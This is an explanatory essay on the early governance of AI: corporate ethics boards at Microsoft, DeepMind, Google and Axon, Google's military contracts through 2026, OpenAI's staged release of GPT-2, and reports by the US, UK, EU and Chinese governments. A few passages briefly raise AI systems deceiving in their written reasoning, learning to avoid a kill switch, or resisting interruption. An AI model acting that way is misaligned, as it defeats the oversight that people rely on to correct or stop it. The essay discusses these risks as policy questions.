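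### Advisers inside Microsoft and DeepMind

Microsoft's Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) could also only advise, but it advised the people who ran the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that it had 20 members and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Horvitz, who helped to lead it, said in April 2018 that Microsoft had cut off "significant sales" on its advice, and that in other cases the company had written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using a product for face recognition. He did not name the customers, so nobody outside could check how much business Microsoft had given up. If he was right, Aether directly affected what its company sold, which nobody has shown for the Partnership. The cases he described were about present harms.

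In October 2017 DeepMind announced DeepMind Ethics and Society, a research unit whose themes included privacy and fairness, the economic effects of AI, and the management of AI risk. It therefore responded to both present harms and the long-term warnings about AI. The timing suggests that it was also a response to the information commissioner's ruling against one of DeepMind's partner hospitals three months earlier. The unit's outside fellows included Nick Bostrom, the economist Jeffrey Sachs and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey. They could study and publish, but they had no part in approving DeepMind's projects. The unit was also separate from the secretive ethics board that DeepMind had obtained when Google bought the company.

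### Project Maven

Google adopted its principles under pressure from its staff. In April 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, because analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google supplied software for the project, and many employees learned of this only in early 2018.

Google defended the software by saying that it flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive purposes. Employees replied that the same images could help somebody choose a target. In April they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 people signed the letter, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague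 Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned in May, though other reports at the time put the number at about a dozen.

On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google valued the contract at only about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. The protest changed Google's plans, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir.

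### Google's AI Principles

Six days later Pichai published seven principles, which he called "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The 4 types of AI Google says it won't develop*. Google's AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit these principles. Military work prompted the principles, but most of them address present harms. They barely address advanced AI, apart from a promise to follow good practice from AI safety research.

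Google's *AI Principles* also had a section on applications that the company would not pursue. It would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it)
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
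- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

These rules might not have excluded Project Maven. Injury is not the principal purpose of software that labels vehicles in a video, and whether the software "directly" helps cause injury depends on how the labels are used. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* also quoted Pichai as saying that Google would keep working with the armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

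For technologies with both harmless and harmful uses, Google listed four things to consider: the technology's main purpose, whether it was unique or widely available, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was offering a general tool or building a custom one. If an army rented the same image-recognition service that Google sells to shops, its main purpose would be peaceful, competitors would offer something similar, and Google would build nothing special. If the army asked for a custom system to track people on a battlefield, all three answers would change. But the army might also use the rented service to track people. The four factors worked best where Google could tell what a customer was doing, and suppliers of cloud computing often can't see that.

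Google itself decided what its principles required. In December 2018 it described a review process with three levels: a team that first assessed new projects, products and deals; a group of senior specialists; and a council of executives for the hardest cases. It said it had completed more than 100 reviews and gave one result, a decision not to sell a general-purpose face recognition service yet. Two months earlier it had withdrawn from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

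Employees could cite the principles when they objected to company decisions. On 16 May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter arguing that military contracts broke Google's own rules. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reported that they wanted Google to cut off military users and set up a new governance body to keep them out. The letter did not single out any one army or conflict. Staff were worried by reports that Google was selling DeepMind's technology through cloud contracts to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Google answered that it complied with its principles, and that Project Nimbus, the Israeli contract it shares with Amazon, was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But an army could still use the services in ways that Google had not intended.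 Four employees told *Time* that the letter had received no meaningful response.

### The council that never met

On 26 March 2019, Google also announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside group that was to meet four times that year and could only advise. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, listed the subjects it was to discuss, including the use of AI by authoritarian states, algorithms that produce unequal outcomes, and military work. These subjects again reflected concerns about present harms and military uses of AI.

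People protested against the appointments of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Employees objected to James's past remarks about transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,400 signed a petition to remove her. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, turned down his place because he did not think the council was the right forum. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council and said it could not function as the company had wanted.

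Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the council, thought a politically mixed panel made sense and did not believe Google wanted it for show. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another technology company over Project Maven, told O'Brien and Lerman that a board with no authority to restrain a company looks like publicity. Other critics called such efforts "ethics washing". The council ended too early to settle the disagreement. But a body that can only advise depends on people trusting its members, and Google had named all eight before finding out whether its staff would trust them. For roughly this reason, Schuett and colleagues recommend that a separate committee choose a board's first members.

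### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the whole section on applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the change from screenshots of the old page. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, by then a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles in a post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security (Fortune, 2025).

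The new text, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep Google's work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human rights, which in 2018 defined a kind of product Google would not build, are now a goal for its oversight. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, objected that Google had replaced a commitment with vague language.

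Hassabis based his claim that the principles had not changed on a test he called fundamental, that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 document included that test only in its exclusion for overall harm, not in its exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Google's principles therefore used to forbid it to build a weapon even if it thought the weapon would do far more good than harm, but they no longer do.

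There is a case for the change. Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that it isn't realistic to fix bright lines years in advance, because people will probably draw them in the wrong places. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had also led many people in the industry to see military work differently. Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, answers that a principle is useful because it stops people talking themselves out of it later. I think Turner has the better argument here, because Google could have moved the line, for instance by allowing systems that shoot down missiles, and kept a ban on weapons that select human targets without a person's control.

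### The dispute over classified work in 2026

The Pentagon asked AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused in February 2026 because it wanted contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government excluded it from the work and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Decoder reported that more than 900 Google employees publicly asked their company to support Anthropic's limits. Others petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to refuse any deal that violated those limits. In 2018, Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

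Google signed in April anyway. Transformer found no internal announcement of the deal. The closest it found was a staff newsletter note in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, wrote that Google supported the emerging consensus on lawful use of AI, but did not mention a deal. The contract's clause on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate human oversight", but Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that this does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

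Turner resigned in June and published his reasons in July. His proposal to Hassabis would have required human control over each use of force, and barred the military from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. The chief scientist would have chosen a seven-person body to review defence contracts. It could only have given advice and delayed a deal by up to ten days, but all of Google's AI staff would have received a yearly report of any decisions in which executives overruled it. His objection was partly about advanced AI. Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and he doubted that anyone with the right training would do so on a classified network.

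Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful enough for military and classified settings (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). Sofia Liguori objected to Google's existing contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with researchers who were leaving other posts that autumn because they feared AI would turn against humanity.

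Google says it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. It also says that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Google probably does check contracts against its principles, but this rules out less than it did in 2018 because the principles no longer exclude weapons.

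The review process can still stop a project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. Records seen by Bloomberg News refer to an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. The purpose of a drone swarm is obvious, but reviewers have little to assess under the classified contract because Google may never learn what the military does with its models.

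Employee protest changed Google's course in 2018 but not in 2026. Refusing had greater consequences the second time, as the treatment of Anthropic showed, and Google's competitors had already accepted. The Pentagon named eight companies when it announced its agreements on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google had also become less tolerant of dissent, and in 2024 it fired dozens of employees who protested against Project Nimbus. The loss of the 2018 text may also have mattered, because employees could no longer argue that Google was breaking its own published rule.

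### Axon takes advice, then ignores it

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board in 2018. It did so because of present harms, above all the risk that police would use inaccurate or biased technology on the public. The board could only advise. It met officially twice a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided staff for the board and helped write its reports.

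In June 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because it found that the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being, giving up a product that its police customers might well have bought. The company announced this publicly, which made the decision harder to reverse quietly.

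The arrangement broke down three years later. In spring 2022 a majority of the board advised Axon against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced, without consulting the board, that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, by Schuett and colleagues' count, and Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. It later appointed a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

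Axon's decision against face recognition did not last either. In December 2025, when the board that had advised against the technology was already gone, the company began testing it on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

### Comparing the boards

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into questions about its duties, legal form, members, decisions and resources. The bodies described here differ on four of these questions: who appoints the members, what they see, whether they can stop the company, and whether they publish. The table also includes Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. It does not oversee AI development, but Schuett and colleagues found no other board whose decisions bind its company.

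| Body | Who chose the members | What it saw | Could it stop the company? | What it published | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Aether | Microsoft | Questions from inside the company | No, it advised leaders | Little about individual cases | Present harms |
| DeepMind Ethics and Society | DeepMind | Its own research topics | No | Research | Present harms and advanced AI |
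| Google's internal review | Google | New projects, products and deals | Yes, but Google's executives had the last word | Totals and selected results | Military work |
| Google's 2019 council | Google | Nothing, as it never met | No | Nothing; it had planned a report | Present harms and military work |
| Axon's board | Axon | Products that Axon brought to it | No | Two annual reports | Present harms in policing |
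| Meta's Oversight Board | A special committee at first | Disputed decisions about posts | Yes, on those posts | Its rulings | Disputes over online speech |

Groups inside a company could learn the most, because employees know what is being planned and whom to ask, but management can dissolve them at any time. In March 2023 Microsoft dissolved an ethics team that had helped its designers apply the company's principles, though it kept Aether, a separate group. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they rely on the company for information. Axon's board could give useful advice about face recognition when the company asked for it, but could not comment beforehand on drones in schools because it wasn't consulted.

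Schuett and colleagues argue that a binding veto requires a separate legal body and a contract, and that even then the company could break the contract and pay damages. They expect few companies to agree to one. Meta's example shows that such a veto is possible, but restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, whereas a veto over a new AI model could cost a company billions. They also warn that a board can do harm if other teams rely on it and check risks less carefully themselves. They reason from a few cases and do not measure whether boards reduce harm, so their paper is more useful as a list of things to decide than as proof that any design works.

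Ethics board members who lack a veto can still resign in public. That worked at Axon, at least for a while, because nine members left at once over a single announcement and could explain exactly what was wrong with it. At Google in 2026, employees resigned one at a time over several months, after the company had signed.

Schuett and colleagues also propose that a board could oversee the company's response if tests showed that a new model had dangerous abilities. That response might include warning the government and agreeing with other laboratories to pause. None of the early boards is known to have had this task.

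## When did laboratories begin to hold back models and research?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, because it was concerned that other people might misuse the full model. OpenAI's own staff made this decision, not an ethics board. AI companies had kept research secret before, but usually to protect their intellectual property.

### The norm of open publication and the case against it

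Machine-learning researchers in the 2010s shared most of their work. They put their papers online, often with the source code, and according to IEEE Spectrum, laboratories routinely shared data and trained models too. In 2018, Google released BERT, an influential language model, for anyone to download. Sharing lets researchers check and build on each other's results, and lets people without a large budget use the best methods.

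A year before GPT-2, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether researchers should sometimes publish less. Their report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and three of its 26 authors were from OpenAI. They considered only deliberate misuse of technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, so their case did not depend on superintelligence. They argued that AI is dual-use, meaning the same tool can help or harm, and that publishing everything by default also gives criminals better tools. Computer security researchers, by contrast, already had a custom of telling the developer when they found a flaw in important software and waiting for a repair before publishing.

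Openness is also a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish a vague description of what it achieved, an outline of the method, or the complete code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less it shares, the more skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the result. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which a fraudster could use at once if it came ready to run. They suggested three alternatives to full publication:

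- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available, and then decide how much to publish.
- **Central access.** Customers would send requests to a model on the developer's computers without ever receiving the model. The developer could limit how fast they use it and prohibit harmful uses in its terms.
- **Selective sharing.** Only organisations that meet certain conditions, such as good security or agreeing to inspections, would receive the most hazardous work.

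All three slow legitimate research, and central access also gives power to whoever runs the service. Some people at the workshop thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues also doubted that withholding code could stop a determined and well-funded attacker, who could steal it. They thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. They offered the alternatives as questions for research rather than rules, and warned that companies should not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive is competition.

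### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which OpenAI published on 14 February, reported that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

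The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld that version, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a model less than a tenth of the size, and the code for generating text with it. The team worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI had already adapted the model to write Amazon reviews.

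Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, had worked on the 2018 report. OpenAI also cited its Charter, in which it had said it expected to publish less. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

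In May OpenAI adopted a plan for staged release, which means publishing smaller or more restricted versions of a model first so that people can study misuse before the next release. The table lists the four steps. Its scores come from a survey that asked people to rate how credible they found the models' writing, on a scale up to 10.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score | What OpenAI published with the model |
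|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | None reported | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four models |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

(OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

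### What researchers learned between the releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) is OpenAI's account of its research with outside partners. Four institutions received the larger models early. Cornell studied whether people believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

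Researchers at Cornell ran the credibility survey. The score rose by 0.65 between the 355-million and 774-million models but by only 0.19 between the 774-million model and the full one. The smaller second increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A weakness of this reasoning is that it compares each model only with the one before it. A developer that always does this can reach a dangerous model through small steps, none of which looks alarming.

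In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. Someone had picked out some of the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist probably would, so the result shows what a person can do with the model rather than how good its average output was. OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

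OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's writing, but OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Lower accuracy produces many false alarms when few articles are fake. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and the program was also right about 95% of the human ones. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine articles, so more than four-fifths of the flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI also found that larger models' writing was harder to recognise.

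OpenAI also looked for misuse by amateurs with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done it. The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI was more likely to find amateurs than governments, because governments rarely discuss their plans on public forums, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

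### Why the full model came out in November

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Several other developers also held back models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

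This restraint did not last. Days after OpenAI's August release, two recent graduates of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and Google released one with 11 billion parameters in October.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). By then it had little safety reason to wait, because the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and releasing it would help people working on detection. OpenAI acknowledged that others had already released larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

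### The objections, and how they held up

VentureBeat reported that critics including François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, called the February announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance and asked them to hold their stories until a set time. The Next Web considered this normal practice but thought the headlines that followed were absurd for an improved text generator. The digital rights group EFF complained that a few journalists had been able to try the full model before OpenAI published its research, and cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

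Holding back the model brought OpenAI attention a month before it created a company to raise billions of dollars. But some of its staff had argued for this kind of caution a year earlier, and it then spent nine months on follow-up research, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. EFF's complaint holds whatever the motive was, because most of the independent researchers who could have corrected the more excited headlines could not test the model.

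Other critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that "we're still very far away from the risks". TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) argued that AI alone cannot spread fake news, since a propagandist with unlimited text still needs an audience. Some people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had not destroyed trust in photographs. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

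The evidence from 2019 supports the critics on GPT-2, although the full model was public for only the last weeks of the year. The broader worry about language models was right but early. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, though none of the operations seemed to have gained much of an audience.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, thought any of tens of equally strong laboratories might make an advance like GPT-2 within a month or two. He was right that others could do it, but more than six months passed before anyone else published a model of the same size. OpenAI used that time to learn how convincing the model's text was and how hard it was to detect, but by November nobody had a reliable defence. The delay mainly kept the full model from people without $50,000 worth of computing, as Brundage and colleagues had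 expected withholding code to do.

Those people included many honest researchers. Anandkumar objected that the decision hurt students and academics with few resources, and Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that it slowed research without any real long-term safety benefit. The harm was short-lived, because anyone could download the full model after nine months. OpenAI had also chosen which outsiders could study the larger models early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose them instead, because researchers who depend on a company for access may be afraid to publish results that embarrass it.

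OpenAI's main reply was that later models would be more dangerous, and GPT-2 was a chance for the field to practise deciding what to publish while mistakes would still do little harm. There is a good argument for caution, because a company that withholds a model can release it later but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. But people who hear a warning about a fairly harmless model may take the next one less seriously. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai the next day published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out the case for release, but he would not say whether OpenAI had made the wrong choice.

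OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 started a debate about publication norms. The Partnership on AI began a project on the subject with OpenAI's help, and the Washington think tank CNAS called for such norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) uses GPT-2 as an example of managers turning a written policy into a procedure, since OpenAI reviewed the effects of each release before deciding on the next. But the procedure was voluntary, and one developer could not keep a capability out of circulation once another published it.

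### From staged release to controlled access

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, only through an online interface, instead of publishing the model in stages as it had with GPT-2. It approved users individually until late 2021. This was the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described. It let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off offenders, which it could not do with a model on somebody else's computer. OpenAI also said that selling access would help pay for its research.

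Developers who tried to control the release of their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had trouble keeping them secure. In 2022 Stability AI put its image generator Stable Diffusion online as a service, planning to publish the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week. Meta published the weights of the next version itself.

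Companies also began to hold back research. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or methods, citing competition and safety. Developers including Meta and several Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of some models.

OpenAI could control the risk from GPT-2 only by choosing which size to publish. A developer that instead provides access through an interface can offer the same model to different people on different terms, and change those terms later. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

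## What did governments, standards bodies and research institutes prepare?

Before 2020, governments mostly published reports and plans, although they could have set rules for every AI developer. Standards bodies wrote voluntary guidance for companies, and universities opened research centres, usually with private money. The clearest binding rule came from the United States Defense Department and predated the public warnings about advanced AI.

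### The Pentagon's order of 2012

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012. According to the National Science and Technology Council's White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the directive requires senior officials to review and approve any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself with lethal force. They must do so before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field the weapon. The directive also requires rigorous testing and trained operators, but it neither bans such weapons nor encourages them.

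Designers must also leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A similar phrase in Google's 2026 Pentagon contract drew criticism for the same reason. Although the directive dealt with faulty or misused weapons rather than AGI, it gave particular officials the power to refuse at two fixed points, which few of the companies' early measures did. It bound only one department, so the council recommended in 2016 that the government complete a single policy on autonomous weapons.

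### The White House report of October 2016

The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, prepared its report after five public workshops and 161 written responses. The report defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It described the fear that such systems might improve themselves until people could no longer control them, but concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

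Its reason was that the government should follow almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. Existing systems already had security, privacy and safety problems, and work on those would build the capacity to handle worse ones. This reasoning is sensible if AGI is certain to be decades away, but weaker if the timing is uncertain, because some precautions are worth taking only if the fears might be right. For example, a government that took the fears seriously might want the power to inspect a laboratory or delay a model, and passing a law to grant that power could take years.

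The council was also more confident about timing than its evidence allowed. In the report's covering letter, it called machines with broad, human-level intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. For both to be right, the chance would have to rise from very small to about 50% between 2036 and 2040. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it had grounds for caution, because a review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most had predicted AGI within 20 years.

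The council did want warning of AGI. It made three recommendations on milestones, meaning achievements that might show a big advance was near:

- its own subcommittee on AI should monitor progress, update a list of milestones and report regularly to senior officials (Recommendation 10)
- the government should monitor AI in other countries, especially progress towards milestones (Recommendation 11)
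- industry should keep the government informed, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon" (Recommendation 12)

Some researchers at the workshops had suggested watching for a single system that handles many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housecleaning a person can. Others had suggested looking for one method that replaces several specialised ones. A third group named particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

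By the early 2020s, language models had made great progress on the last two kinds of milestone, and a single model could translate, write poetry and program. The housecleaning robot has proved harder to build. The council's list was therefore reasonable, but the council did not recommend what the government should do when a system reached a milestone. The council also foresaw that commercial competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, yet it left industry's reporting voluntary.

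President Obama took a similar view. In an interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he said there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks for general intelligence. He expected later generations to see general intelligence coming and work out what to do, and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

MIRI also reproduced some of the written responses. Nick Bostrom's institute proposed four topics on which research could already begin, including how to stop an intelligent system from resisting interruption. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, although the argument for concern did not depend on sentience. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but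 it still called safety research urgent and asked for funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

The council endorsed AI safety engineering in Recommendation 19, but addressed it to AI and safety professionals and their professional societies. It asked no agency to act and attached no funding. Recommendation 13 asked the government to prioritise basic and long-term AI research, but did not reserve any of it for safety.

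Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public.

### A British proposal for a standing commission

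The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on the same day, 12 October 2016. The report concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should start at once. The committee noticed that companies, professional bodies and the European Parliament were writing ethical rules, but it could not tell whether they were learning from each other. It quoted the head of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, who had written that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

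The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing and applying AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Its members would include engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, charities and the public.

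The idea came partly from people who studied AI's long-term risks. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They had proposed a body modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the early 1980s. The model was ambitious because Warnock's inquiry led to an act of Parliament and a regulator that licenses fertility clinics.

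According to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), ministers replied to the committee on 16 January 2017. They never created the commission it had described, but in 2018 they set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that worked mostly on existing uses of data and AI.

### The European Parliament and the kill switch

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted the Parliament's position on robots. In *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. She wrote that if people did not prepare, this could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species".

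The Parliament adopted a milder text on 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) still raises the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect, now "in the long-term", but omits the draft's warnings about control and survival. However, members added requests that make the most sense if those dangers are real. They called it essential that people have control over intelligent machines at all times, and they asked for research into the possible long-term risks of AI, whereas Delvaux's draft had asked for short-term checks on research results. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

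The clause on kill switches is in an annex, in a model licence under which robot designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". This wording is loose enough for a designer to argue that a switch was inconsistent with the product's purpose. The licence also has no rule for a robot that learns to avoid its switch, a problem Orseau and Armstrong had studied the year before. This hardly mattered for the robots on sale in 2017, because none could plan to keep itself running.

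Most of the resolution concerned who should pay when a robot causes harm. Members proposed compulsory insurance, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for AI. They also asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing damage they cause. This proposal fitted poorly with the code of conduct in the annex, which treats humans, not robots, as responsible. More than 150 experts objected in a 2018 open letter, partly because the proposal might let manufacturers escape liability, and the Commission did not take it up.

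### China's plan for 2030

*The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), issued by China's State Council, was mainly a plan for China to catch up in AI and then lead. It aimed for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* calls it an aspirational document.

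The plan also set a goal for China to have its first AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing and controlling AI's safety by 2025. Officials were to watch for risks and keep development "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan named employment as the main near-term concern and social ethics as the main long-term one. It mentioned general AI as a subject for theoretical research but did not discuss losing control of it. China's government therefore planned for rules earlier and more specifically than America's did, but for different dangers.

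### Standards and shared principles

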